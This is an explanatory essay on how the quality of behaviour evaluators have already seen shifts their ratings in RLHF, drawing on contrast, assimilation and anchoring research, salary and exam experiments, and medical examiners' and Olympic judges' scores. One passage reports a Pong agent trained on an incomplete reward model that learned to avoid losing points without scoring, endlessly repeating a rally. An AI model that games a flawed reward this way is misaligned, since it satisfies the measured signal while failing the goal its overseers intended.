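# How the quality of behavior shown to evaluators shapes the feedback they give

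## What evaluators see, and why the mix of quality changes

People train many AI systems by judging samples of the systems' behavior. An evaluator scores an answer, picks the better of two, or presses a button while a simulated robot walks, and a learning algorithm uses these judgments to update the system. Each judgment depends on the behavior being judged, but it can also depend on other behavior the evaluator has seen, particularly its quality.

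Suppose an agent (a program that acts step by step in some environment) plays a driving game with middling skill. It stays on the road, passes a few cars and crashes once. Ana and Ben watch the same one-minute video and rate it from 1 to 10. Ana has just watched half an hour of beginners steering into the barrier, and she gives it a 7. Ben has been watching experts, and he gives it a 4. The video is the *target item*, the behavior whose feedback is in question, and it stays the same while the other behaviors shown change. Those other behaviors, which an evaluator sees before the target item or beside it, are the *context set*. Ana's context set is the beginners, and Ben's is the experts.

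### How a judgment becomes a new model

Feedback comes in a few forms. A score places one output on a scale, say 1 to 5. A choice between two outputs records only which one the evaluator prefers, and sometimes by how much. A pass/fail flag, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer, marks an output as acceptable or unacceptable. Evaluators give running reward while the agent is still acting. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog by setting a slider after every step it took, with praise and treats toward one end and scolding and a mild electric shock toward the other.

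A choice is a relative judgment. The other forms give the evaluator a single thing to judge, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies them as absolute. But it briefly acknowledges that when people see items one after another, all feedback could count as relative to what came before. Ana's 7, though given as an absolute score, may mean something like "much better than the last twenty".

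Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built it as a loop:

1. The agent acts according to its current *policy*, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from the results, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better (or that they are equally good, or that there is no comparing them).
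3. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict those choices by giving every clip a number.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of that predicted reward, and the adjusted agent produces the next clips.

The reward model makes this affordable. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the rest. For two clips A and B, its predicted chance that the person prefers A is

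$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where $r(A)$ is the total reward that the model assigns to clip A. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training moves the numbers until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as they can. (Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so no lead, however large, takes the prediction above 95%.) Only the difference between the two numbers enters the formula, so the choices leave open where zero lies.

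With a chatbot, evaluators see answers to a prompt instead of clips. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that teams commonly train on evaluators' choices between answers and keep scores as extra information. Some datasets, though, turn scores into choices by pairing the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. He also points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two shown, so both can be wrong.

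Nothing in this loop records what the evaluator watched beforehand. Christiano and colleagues stored each judgment as just two clips and a preference. If a team fits a reward model by squared error to scores that include both Ana's 7 and Ben's 4, the model will tend to predict 5.5 for the middling driver. If the team collected its scores early in training, when every evaluator was in Ana's position, the prediction will be nearer 7. Metz and colleagues propose recording the evaluator's situation and giving it to the reward model along with the judgment, which would at least make a correction possible.

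### Why the mix keeps moving

In RLHF, it is hard to show evaluators the same mix of good and bad behavior throughout training, because the system they are evaluating is supposed to improve.

Christiano and colleagues took their first clips from an untrained agent with random settings, so evaluators first saw flailing. The clips improved as the agent did. The researchers also lowered the rate of questions in inverse proportion to training time, so evaluators made about as many judgments between steps one million and two million as between two million and four million. Early play was therefore overrepresented in what evaluators saw. The software also drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it showed and kept those on which several versions of the reward model disagreed most, so the clips shown weren't a fair sample of the agent's behavior at any stage.

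Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the judgments at the start, which would avoid the drift, but it worked poorly. They used software in place of human evaluators, so human inconsistency was not a factor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned from early play and captured only part of what the game rewards.

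Later theory gives reasons to expect this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that as the policy moves away from the one that produced the judged outputs, the reward model can stop being the best fit for the new outputs, and more judgments of the old ones won't fix this. The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, which seems safe. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound with a term for this mismatch between old and new outputs, and collecting judgments on outputs closer to the current policy's can shrink that term.

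So teams keep collecting preference data. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on a family of chat models, describes a cycle in which more preference data gave better reward models, which gave better chat models. The better chat models produced a different distribution of answers, and the reward model had to stay accurate on those too. Lambert says that under a typical contract, a data vendor delivers weekly batches for about six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see a clearly better model by week four or five. An evaluator who stays for the whole contract may see obvious mistakes in the early answers and few in the later ones.

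When a model improves over time, the improvement can hide a change in the evaluator's standards. If their idea of a normal answer rises exactly as fast as the model improves, the average score stays at 5 every week and doesn't reflect any of the progress.

The source of the outputs matters as well as the date. *On-policy data* are outputs sampled from the model now in training. *Off-policy data* come from any other source, such as an earlier version, a different model, or people. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning proper, "on-policy" means the most recent form of the policy, while people who work with preference data stretch it to cover the current family of models. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) applies "off-policy" to answers that the model itself generated before training began, which would count as on-policy in the looser sense Lambert describes. In offline RLHF,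 as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, the team has only a dataset from before training, while in online RLHF it can gather new judgments during training. A dataset sampled from the starting model is on-policy when training begins and becomes less so as the model changes.

Teams often have reason to combine data sources, since *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that on-policy data do not always train the better model. Combining sources also changes which answers evaluators see alongside each other. If a team adds a much stronger model's answers to the queue, the answers of the model in training are in the same position as Ben's middling driver.

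Filtering can also change the mix of quality that evaluators see, depending on when it happens. *OffSeeker* (2026), on training agents for research tasks, has a language model score several attempts at each task, then keeps the top two and the bottom two and makes four pairs from them. Because the scoring comes first, the evaluator still sees the middling attempts, and only the learner misses them. A team that filtered this way *before* asking people for judgments would show them successes and failures with nothing in between. Sometimes researchers vary the mix deliberately. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes software for studying feedback. The software can show evaluators episodes from agents of different skill levels, partly because the quality of feedback may differ between the beginning and end of training.

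### Contrast, assimilation, anchoring and adaptation

Psychologists had names for these shifts long before anyone trained a chatbot.

A *contrast effect* is a shift in judgment away from the context. The target looks better after poor items and worse after good ones, as it did to Ana and Ben.

An *assimilation effect* is a shift in judgment toward the context. For example, an evaluator who has read nine excellent answers gives a mediocre tenth the benefit of the doubt and scores it higher than they would have after nine poor ones.

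*Anchoring* is the tendency for judgments to shift toward a starting value, such as an earlier score or a first example. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), people who saw an anchor value gave a chatbot ratings closer to that value than people who saw none. Their ratings were also generally more consistent, so consistent ratings aren't necessarily accurate.

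*Adaptation* is a gradual change in the level an evaluator treats as normal. In *Context-dependent categorization*, people sorted squares by size, and the boundary between "small" and "large" followed the average of the squares they had been seeing. Adaptation can produce contrast, because once the normal level rises, an unchanged item falls below it.

Contrast and assimilation shift ratings in opposite directions, and both can occur in one session. Because they can cancel out, an average score that stays the same when the context changes is weak evidence that context had no influence.

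### Perception, scale use and message

These names describe only which way the feedback moves, not what changed in the evaluator. Ana's 7 and Ben's 4 could have quite different causes.

Ana's perception may have changed, so that after half an hour of crashes the middling driver really does look smooth to her. In that case, if someone asked her to guess its lap time instead of rating it, she would guess a time that was too short.

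Ana and Ben may instead have had the same impression but used the scale differently. Ana has learned to save 1 for cars that crash into the barrier, and Ben has learned to save 10 for experts, so they give different scores. In that case, they would still agree if asked to estimate a lap time.

Evidence on anchoring suggests that a shift in ratings doesn't always come from a change in how people use the scale, which would be the easiest kind of shift to correct. *Anchoring without scale distortion* found that an anchor still influenced people's estimates after twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale, while the number they had considered immediately before the estimate had no substantial effect. If the anchor worked by distorting the scale, those twelve questions should have distorted it again.

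The remaining possibility is that the evaluator changed what the rating was meant to tell the driver. Suppose Ana believes she is teaching one driver, and that it was hitting the barrier an hour ago. She gives it a 7 to mean "yes, more of this". Ben believes his driver has slipped from expert play, so he gives it a 4 to mean "you can do better". Their ratings could differ even if they agree on how good the driving is and what the numbers on the scale ordinarily stand for.

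Running reward shows this most clearly. In the virtual dog study, people who had watched the dog take a forbidden shortcut tended to reward the first step of a legal but roundabout route. People who had already watched it take that route, or a better one, tended to punish the same step. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is good teaching. If three possible actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the teacher rewards improvement over what the learner usually does, then a learner that usually picks the worst action gets +1 for the action worth 2, while a learner that usually picks the best gets −1 for it, even though the teacher values the action the same in both cases.

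Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reached a related conclusion from three sets of experiments in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. They found that people strongly tend to use reward and punishment as signals for the learner to interpret, rather than as quantities for it to maximize. They illustrate the difference with a dog, Fido, whose owner gives him a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. If Fido works out what the biscuits mean, he goes inside, but if he only wants biscuits, he walks back and forth on the path forever.

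Any algorithm that learns from human feedback relies on an assumption about what that feedback depends on, even if its designers never considered it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) distinguishes policy-independent models of feedback, which assume that a judgment depends only on the quality of the action, from policy-dependent ones, which let it also depend on how the agent currently behaves. TAMER, an early algorithm for learning from rewards that a person gives as the agent acts, makes the policy-independent assumption. There was reason to doubt that assumption by 2018, when the research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* listed policy-dependent rewards among the reasons people do poorly at training agents with direct numerical reward.

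The remedies also differ. If scale use has shifted, a statistician can rescale the scores afterwards. If Ana's perception has shifted, rescaling alone won't restore her accurate view of the driving. If the message has shifted, the feedback may contain no error to remove, and the learner may just be misinterpreting it.

The raw record rarely shows which of these happened. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected real-time feedback from 50 evaluators on three games and found stretches of nearly identical behavior that received very different values at different moments. It concludes that human feedback is inconsistent. That may well be right, but the record would look much the same if an evaluator rewarded improvement and then stopped rewarding it, or was slow to move the slider.

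If the target item stays the same but the context set changes, what happens to the feedback and to what a model learns from it? The feedback can change a great deal without changing what the model learns. For example, if a run of poor examples raises every score in a session by two points, a reward model that learns only which of two outputs in that session scored higher will learn exactly what it would have learned without the increase.

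## Theories of relative judgment and what they predict

Psychologists have tried to predict gaps like the one between Ana's 7 and Ben's 4 since the 1940s. Their theories differ on whether a rating depends on the context set's average quality, its best and worst items, or how many of its items are worse than the target. The difference matters in practice because a team that chooses what evaluators see can change any one of these and leave the others nearly the same.

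### Judging against the average

Harry Helson's *adaptation-level theory* (1947) has the simplest formula. People pool the relevant things they have experienced into a single average, the adaptation level, and judge a new item by its distance from that average:

$$J = c\,(S - A)$$

Here $S$ is the item's perceived value, $A$ is the adaptation level and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose every driving clip has a true quality between 0 and 100, and the middling clip is at 50. If Ana's clips averaged 20 and Ben's averaged 80, the middling clip is 30 points above her adaptation level and 30 below his.

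In Helson's theory, the adaptation level averages over people's past experience as well as what they see in the current session. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) describes a 1963 study in which Rethlingshafer and Hinckley asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Ten-year-olds put it at 36 on average, college students at 41, and people in their seventies at about 49. An evaluator who uses the best chatbots every day presumably starts a rating session with a higher adaptation level than someone who has never used one.

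### Adding the endpoints and the ranks

Allen Parducci proposed *range-frequency theory* in the 1960s as an alternative. It assumes that people keep track of the whole distribution of items, and that their ratings are a compromise between two habits. One habit is to divide the scale evenly over the range from the worst item to the best, which speech researchers know as range-equalizing bias. The other is to use each part of the scale about equally often. As a formula:

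$$J = wR + (1-w)F$$

$R$ is the item's position between the lowest item ($R = 0$) and the highest ($R = 1$). $F$ is the fraction of the other items that rank below it. The weight $w$ sets the balance between $R$ and $F$, and is typically about 0.5 in studies, according to Birnbaum and Rouvere.

In a set of five clips worth 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90 points, the 50-point clip is halfway between the worst and the best, so $R = 0.5$. It is worth more than three of the other four, so $F = 0.75$. With $w = 0.5$, $J = 0.625$. On a scale from 1 to 5, where the rating is $1 + 4J$, the clip gets a 3.5.

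In *Decision by sampling*, Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed in 2006 that people judge an item only by its rank. In this theory, people recall a sample of comparable items, compare the target with each and count how many it beats. They can tell which of two items is better but not by how much, so the target's distance from the best and worst items doesn't affect the judgment. Ungemach and colleagues point out in *How Incidental Values From the Environment* that because the sample comes from memory, it can include values people have met by chance outside the task.

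The table works out all three theories for a few sets of clips. Each set includes the target.

| Clips in the set | Target | Distance from mean (adaptation level) | Rating from rank alone (decision by sampling) | Rating from range and rank (range-frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 50, 90 | 50 | +10 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10, 50, 70, 80, 90 | 50 | −10 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
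| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 50 | −20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 60 | +10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10, 30, 50, 60, 100 | 60 | +10 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Every theory predicts a lower judgment of the 50-point clip as the rest of the set improves, so an experiment built this way would show contrast but wouldn't distinguish the theories. The 60-point clip does distinguish them. Both of its sets average 50, so adaptation-level theory predicts the same judgment in each. Range-frequency theory predicts a drop from 5.0 to about 3.6, because the clip is the best in the narrow set but only second best in the wide one. Showing every evaluator the same average quality may therefore not control for context, and judgments of the same clip could still differ by more than a point on a five-point scale.

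Range-frequency theory also predicts that the set of clips an evaluator sees can change ratings unevenly, not just shift them all by the same amount. If one evaluator sees clips with scores of {10, 20, 30, 50, 90} and another sees {10, 50, 70, 80, 90}, the theory predicts that both will rate the worst clip 1 and the best clip 5, but that the first will rate the 50-point clip 3.5 and the second will rate it 2.5. Adding a constant to one evaluator's ratings, or stretching them evenly, can't make the two evaluators agree on all three clips.

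The theories also make different predictions about the average rating, which many teams would track to see whether a model is improving. Adaptation-level theory predicts that the average judgment within a set is always neutral, since distances from a mean sum to zero. Decision by sampling predicts that it is always 3.0. Range-frequency theory predicts that the average reflects only part of an improvement. The clips in {10, 50, 70, 80, 90} are 20 points better on average than those in {10, 20, 30, 50, 90}, and their average ratings would be 3.5 and 2.5 on a fixed scale from 10 to 90. The theory predicts 3.25 and 2.75, so the difference is half as large.

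Under this theory, a single excellent item can greatly lower the ratings of the others. In {10, 30, 50, 55, 60}, the 50-point clip gets a 3.6. If the best clip is worth 100 instead of 60, the 50-point clip gets a 2.9, even though its rank is the same. Birnbaum and Rouvere draw the odd corollary that people should avoid a wonderful experience they can have only once, because it would stretch their range and spoil ordinary experiences.

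### Tests with salaries

Birnbaum and Rouvere ran two experiments for which the theories predict different results. In one, people imagined finding a list of what 22 equally productive colleagues earned, and rated from 1 to 7 how happy they would be with each salary. The two versions of the list both ran from $40,000 to $52,000 and shared seven salaries, but the other fifteen were concentrated in different parts of the range. A salary of $46,000 was 9th from the bottom on the first list and 14th on the second. The mean of the second list was about $700 higher, so adaptation-level theory predicts that $46,000 will look slightly worse there. Range-frequency theory and decision by sampling predict that it will look better, and people rated it significantly higher on the second list.

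The ratings from the two lists, plotted against salary, crossed twice, near $44,000 and $48,000. A comparison with the mean can't produce that pattern. Three other theories that Birnbaum and Rouvere tested, which use the spread or the endpoints as well as the mean but ignore the ranks, can't produce it either.

The other experiment, with 500 people in its main analysis, used four lists that shared 13 salaries at the same ranks but differed in their lowest salary ($26,000 or $40,000) and highest salary ($52,000 or $70,000). Decision by sampling in its original form predicts that these differences won't affect ratings of the 13 shared salaries. But people were happiest with those salaries when the list ran from $26,000 to $52,000 and least happy when it ran from $40,000 to $70,000. Ratings also rose most steeply with salary on the narrowest list, whereas adaptation-level theory predicts the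 same slope on every list. Only range-frequency theory fits both experiments. Later versions of decision by sampling generate range effects, but Birnbaum and Rouvere note that these versions don't specify what should happen when an experimenter changes the endpoints.

The salaries were hypothetical, and people read the whole list before rating any of them. An evaluator who sees outputs one at a time has to build up the distribution from memory, so the fit may be looser. Showing every evaluator the same items also evidently doesn't give them all the same context. In the first experiment, Birnbaum and Rouvere set aside 104 of 325 participants for unusual answers, and 57 of these had given every salary the same rating. Some gave all 1s and commented that nobody could live on so little, while others gave all 7s and found the same salaries unbelievably high. They had apparently relied on their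 own experience rather than the list. Among full-time workers generally, those who earned more than $52,000 rated the salaries lower than those who earned less.

### Why a judgment might move toward its context

The theories so far predict contrast. One explanation of assimilation starts from the fact that impressions are noisy. An evaluator who isn't sure how good an answer is can improve the guess by taking into account how good such answers usually are. If the noise and the spread of quality both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

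$$\text{estimate} = k\,x + (1-k)\,m, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

where $x$ is the impression, $m$ is the average quality in the context, $\sigma_q$ is the spread of quality and $\sigma_n$ is the size of the noise. When noise and spread are equal, an impression of 50 becomes an estimate of 40 among answers that average 30, and an estimate of 60 among answers that average 70. This is Bayesian inference, and the shift isn't an error if the target really does come from the same source as the rest. If a team has slipped a different model's answer into the queue, it is.

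In adaptation-level theory, the average is the standard of comparison, so a high average makes the target look worse. This account can predict that the same high average makes the target look better, because the average is part of the guess about the target.

In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler trace anchoring to what people have just been thinking about. Someone who considers whether an answer deserves more or less than an 8 thinks of qualities in it that fit an 8, and these still come to mind easily when they choose a score. This would help explain why anchors still had an effect after a dozen intervening questions in *Anchoring without scale distortion*. But Strack and Mussweiler also found contrast when people went on to judge something different enough from what they had compared with the anchor.

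Mussweiler extended the idea to comparison in general in *Comparison processes in social judgment*. People who test whether the target resembles the standard mostly find similarities and shift their judgment toward it, while people who test whether the two differ mostly find differences and shift their judgment away. In *Mental Construal Processes*, Schwarz and Bless (2007) offer a different mechanism, the inclusion/exclusion model. Information about the context causes assimilation when people include it in their idea of the target, and contrast when they exclude it and compare the target against it. An evaluator who believes that ten answers came from one model has some reason to include the first nine when judging the tenth, but might use them as a standard if the tenth carried another model's name.

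Searching for similarities can also change ratings by itself. *Relativity in Social Cognition* (Unkelbach, Alves and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 176 students listed either similarities or differences between two people they knew. Those who listed similarities named more positive traits, presumably because good traits are more common and less varied than bad ones. The pattern reversed for politicians the participants disliked. If this carries over to chatbots, a form that asks how an answer differs from the last one could lower scores when most answers are good and raise them when most are bad.

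### Both directions in one experiment

Ren, Wang and Zhang (2018) tested adaptation-level theory against Bayesian inference in *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*. Each of 64 students saw 693 arrays of black and white dots, for 1.5 seconds each, and estimated the percentage of dots in one color. The researchers split the students into four groups, each of which saw a different distribution of percentages. The first group saw percentages from 1 to 99 equally often. For the second, about half the arrays were at or below 10%, and for the third, about half were at or above 90%. For the fourth, about 60% were near one end or the other.

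Students who saw mostly small percentages gave higher estimates than those who saw mostly large ones. This is a contrast effect, the opposite of what Bayesian inference predicts. Across the whole range, the typical student in the small group overestimated by about 2.5 percentage points, and the typical student in the large group underestimated by about 1.1. The effect is modest, at under four points on a hundred-point scale.

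Adaptation-level theory doesn't fit the results well for the distribution that piled up at both ends. That distribution has the same average as the uniform one, so the theory predicts no difference between the two groups. Yet students who saw it overestimated small percentages and underestimated large ones by more than the uniform group did (one measure of this was significant, but another wasn't). Range-frequency theory predicts the right direction. When 30% of the arrays are at or below 10%, an array of 10% outranks nearly a third of the others, which should raise its estimate. Ren and colleagues hesitate to apply the theory because Parducci developed it for categories, and their students answered on a continuous scale.

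Ren and colleagues also found assimilation from one array to the next, with each estimate shifted slightly toward the student's previous response. This effect was strongest when the two arrays had similar percentages and weakened as the percentages diverged, as if students merged a new impression with the last one only when the two were close. Earlier responses had no detectable effect. Estimates in the same session therefore moved away from what was common overall and toward the student's previous response.

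### When to expect contrast and when assimilation

Most accounts predict assimilation when the context resembles the target and contrast when it is very different. Unkelbach and colleagues describe a careful test of this by Barker and Imhoff, who showed people a neutral computer-generated face beside a second face that varied on a trait in 81 steps, from four standard deviations below neutral to four above. For extraversion, as predicted, judgments of the neutral face moved toward the other face when it was within about one standard deviation of neutral and away from it when it was more extreme. For trustworthiness there was assimilation but no outright contrast, even at the extremes, and for dominance there was only a tendency to contrast. Later studies attributed these discrepancies to the wording of the questions rather than the traits.

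The theory therefore gives the shape of the curve but not how different two outputs must be before contrast begins. Contrast is the better default assumption. Unkelbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Gerber and others in which contrast was the predominant result of social comparison, but they also warn that researchers who habitually pick extreme standards will overestimate it.

In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the pull came only from the previous response, while contrast depended on the whole distribution. Similarly, when people learn a set of tones or lines and then identify them one by one, their answers lean toward the item just before and away from earlier ones. If that holds for evaluators, one excellent answer would slightly raise the next score and lower many of the scores after it.

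Ambiguity should favor assimilation. In the Bayesian formula, more noise gives more weight to the context. People who can't clearly tell the target from its context are also less likely to use one as a standard for the other, and they may mix the two up in memory. Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Context dependency in risky decision making* with a computer game in which players chose between a safe path and one with a hazard that might explode. This target hazard exploded 33% of the time. A second hazard, irrelevant to that choice, exploded 20% of the time for some players and 46.7% for others. Some players read the rates as numbers, and others had to learn them by watching explosions, which should have made confusion more likely.

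Players took more risks with the target hazard when the other hazard was more dangerous. This contrast was about as strong when they had learned the explosion rates by watching as when they had read them. Ambiguity therefore didn't weaken contrast here, although players who had watched enough explosions may no longer have been very uncertain about the rates.

### Does context change the impression or only the rating?

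Range-frequency theory can describe Ana's and Ben's ratings whether or not they saw the driving differently. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, found a way to tell these two cases apart. They asked 160 undergraduates to act as judges and rate the performance of hypothetical students from 1 to 9. Most judges saw each student's scores on two exams, and the rest saw only one score. Some judges rated a class in which most students did badly, and others rated one in which most did well. Each class included the same 40 pairs of exam scores, plus 120 pairs that differed between the classes.

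The method relies on how judges rank the students. If context changes how each exam score looks, and judges then add the two impressions, the ranking can change. In the weak class, scores of 15 and 25 are higher than most, so they might look like 0.6 and 0.85 on a scale where 5 counts as 0 and 35 as 1. A student with 15 and 25 (total 1.45) then seems better than a student with 5 and 35 (total 1.0). In the strong class, 15 and 25 might look like 0.15 and 0.4, so the first student (total 0.55) seems worse than the second, whose total is still 1.0. If context affects only the last step, when the judge turns an overall impression into a number, ratings can rise or fall but the ranking stays the same.

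Judges gave students who appeared in both classes higher ratings in the weak class, as every contrast theory predicts. But once Mellers and Birnbaum had estimated and removed each class's effect on the last step, where judges turn an impression into a rating, the underlying values of the exam scores were virtually identical in the two classes, so context had changed the ratings but not the impressions. The range-frequency formula, applied to the last step alone, fitted the average ratings almost perfectly, with a correlation of .998.

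As a side effect, in the weak class a good second exam added less to the rating when the first exam was already good, while in the strong class it added more. Simple addition or averaging explains both patterns, but someone with data from only one class might have concluded that judges combine exams in some special way. A reward model trained on scores for mostly poor answers could likewise learn that clear writing hardly matters once an answer is accurate, even though the evaluators don't believe that.

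Exam scores are printed numbers, though, so context can't do much to make a 25 look like a 30. When the material is less clear-cut, context does seem to affect more than how people use the rating scale. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that people begin to call purple dots blue as blue dots become rare, which could be a change in either perception or labeling. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* removed the labels by having people judge only how similar colors were, and their judgments still changed when 90% of the colors came from one category. Context can also affect memory. In *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?*, the values that people recalled depended on how densely other values were packed around them. An evaluator who fills in scores at the end of a batch relies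 on that kind of recall.

Other tests replace the rating with a question that has a right answer or a choice that has consequences. The dot experiment asked for a percentage, and contrast remained. This isn't conclusive, since a student who has answered "5%" forty times may start to spread the answers out for variety. The hazard game is stronger evidence because Park and colleagues recorded which path players took, with points at stake, and using a rating scale differently wouldn't lead anyone to take a riskier path.

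Another method is to ask people how different two items are. Birnbaum and Rouvere describe experiments that Mellers and Birnbaum published in 1982, in which people either rated items singly or judged the difference between two of them. The single ratings depended on the distribution of items, as range-frequency theory predicts, but how the differences ranked in size did not. That ranking did depend on the distribution when people had to compare unlike things, such as the darkness of a dot pattern and the size of a circle. People seemed to judge the darkness relative to other darknesses and the size relative to other sizes, and then compare the two positions. An evaluator who has to choose between a more accurate answer and a more polite one faces the same kind of problem. After a run of rude answers, ordinary politeness may seem impressive enough to change which answer the evaluator chooses.

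## Experiments and records of people judging human performance

Grading a trainee doctor's interview with a patient is more like evaluating a chatbot's answer than judging a number such as a salary or exam score is. The interview takes several minutes, and the grader has to notice, remember and weigh what happens. Graders are often professionals applying a written standard, so one might expect context to affect their judgments less.

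### Doctors and lecturers

An experiment published in JAMA in 2012 tested 41 physicians in England and Wales who had experience grading trainees. The physicians watched videos of first-year doctors with patients. The first-year doctors followed scripts that represented good, poor or borderline performances, according to a news release from the University of British Columbia, where one of the researchers worked. The researchers randomly assigned 20 physicians to score three good performances and 21 to score three poor ones. All 41 then scored the same three borderline performances from 1 to 6, where 3 meant borderline.

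| Borderline performances | After three good ones | After three poor ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Share given a failing score | 55% | 24% |
| Share given a passing score | 8% | 40% |

The contrast effect was 0.67 points (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.07), and years of practice made no detectable difference. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, put the typical effect in this line of experiments at 0.6 standard deviations. They attribute 24% of the variation in scores to context and 18% to some examiners being consistently harsher than others.

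The follow-up, *Relatively speaking* (2015), showed 61 clinicians a good, a borderline and a poor performance in varying orders. A single earlier video was enough to produce contrast. The good performance averaged 5.01 after a poor one and 4.36 without that influence, a difference of 1.3 standard deviations. The borderline performance averaged 2.96 after a good one and 3.55 without it, a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. Scores across the series suggested that clinicians compared each performance with an average of the recent ones, not just with the last.

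The clinicians also wrote comments, which the researchers coded without knowing the order of the videos. The tone of the comments shifted in the same way as the scores, but their content didn't. *Relatively speaking* concludes that the effect is more than a difficulty in turning impressions into numbers. The shift in tone is some evidence against the view that context only changes how people use a scale, but it isn't proof, since praise can be relative too. A team that collects written critiques of a model's answers might find that context affects how harshly evaluators describe faults more than which faults they list.

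In an older experiment, reported in *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance* (Murphy and colleagues, 1985), 82 people saw two good or two poor lectures, followed by an average one. They rated the average lecture lower after good lectures than after poor ones, even though the same lecturer gave all three, which might have encouraged people to judge the last as similar to the first two. This contrast appeared both in overall evaluations and in ratings of how often the lecturer had done specific things. In a second study, 71 people rated the last lecture from memory a day later, and the effect was weak and not statistically significant. If distorted memories had caused the contrast, it should have remained strong after the delay.

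Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, objected to the standard design, which compares people who saw good performances with people who saw poor ones but has no group that saw neither. Suppose people rate an average lecture 4.0 if they have seen no other lecture, 4.3 if they have seen good ones, and 4.9 if they have seen poor ones. Seeing good lectures raised the rating, which is assimilation, and seeing poor ones also raised it, which is contrast. The standard design compares only the 4.3 and the 4.9, so both groups appear to show contrast.

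Kravitz and Balzer found this pattern when they added a group of students who saw no other lectures, and had half of all 123 students rate the target a week beforehand. They also found problems with the lectures meant to provide a good context, and found that the earlier rating affected the later one. They recommended abandoning the standard design. The JAMA experiment used that design, so we can't tell how much of the 0.67-point gap came from the good videos and how much from the poor ones. The gap is still real, and it is what matters for a trainee near the pass mark.

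In *Context effects in performance appraisals*, Bravo and Kravitz (1996) included a control condition and found a contrast effect for an average instructor. Poor examples had more influence than good ones.

Yeates and colleagues then looked for a contrast effect in a real medical school exam, where examiners scored videoed performances in between live ones. Some examiners saw a given video after stronger students, and others saw it after weaker ones. The videos averaged 19.5 after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones, on a scale from 6 to 27. The difference wasn't significant. A contrast effect of 0.6 standard deviations would have made scores about two points lower after stronger students than after weaker ones.

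These examiners had task-specific scoring prompts, knew the correct diagnosis and had trained on shared example videos some months earlier. The context was also milder than in the experiments, because even when the preceding students were weaker than the one in the video, the preceding students' average was below the pass mark only 36% of the time. Either difference could explain the result, and the exam can't show which one did.

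### Separating order from quality

Records of real judging cover many more decisions than experiments do, but two neighboring scores can be similar because the performances were similar. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, collected 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Olympic finals and correlated each score with the one the same judge had given just before. The correlation was positive in all eight events, which is consistent with assimilation. But divers attempt harder dives and make more mistakes in later rounds, so scores tend to be higher early on and lower later. This pattern could produce a positive correlation even if judges weren't influenced by their previous scores.

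When Kramer analyzed each round separately, the correlation became negative in six events, between −0.19 and −0.36, and was about zero in the other two. He concludes that judges show contrast. The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because a dive can't follow itself. After the best dive of a round, the next score has to be lower, and eight scores in random order have an average correlation of about −0.14 even if the judges are unbiased. The teams also kept the same order in every round, so a strong pair that happened to follow a weak one did so throughout the event.

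Kramer had expected assimilation because Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner found it in gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports that they found a correlation of 0.31 between neighboring scores after controlling for order of appearance. The control was necessary because coaches tend to put their best gymnast last, as *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) notes. If gymnasts of similar ability also tend to compete next to each other, some of the correlation could reflect real similarity in their performances. A study of the 2009 world championships found no influence of the previous score.

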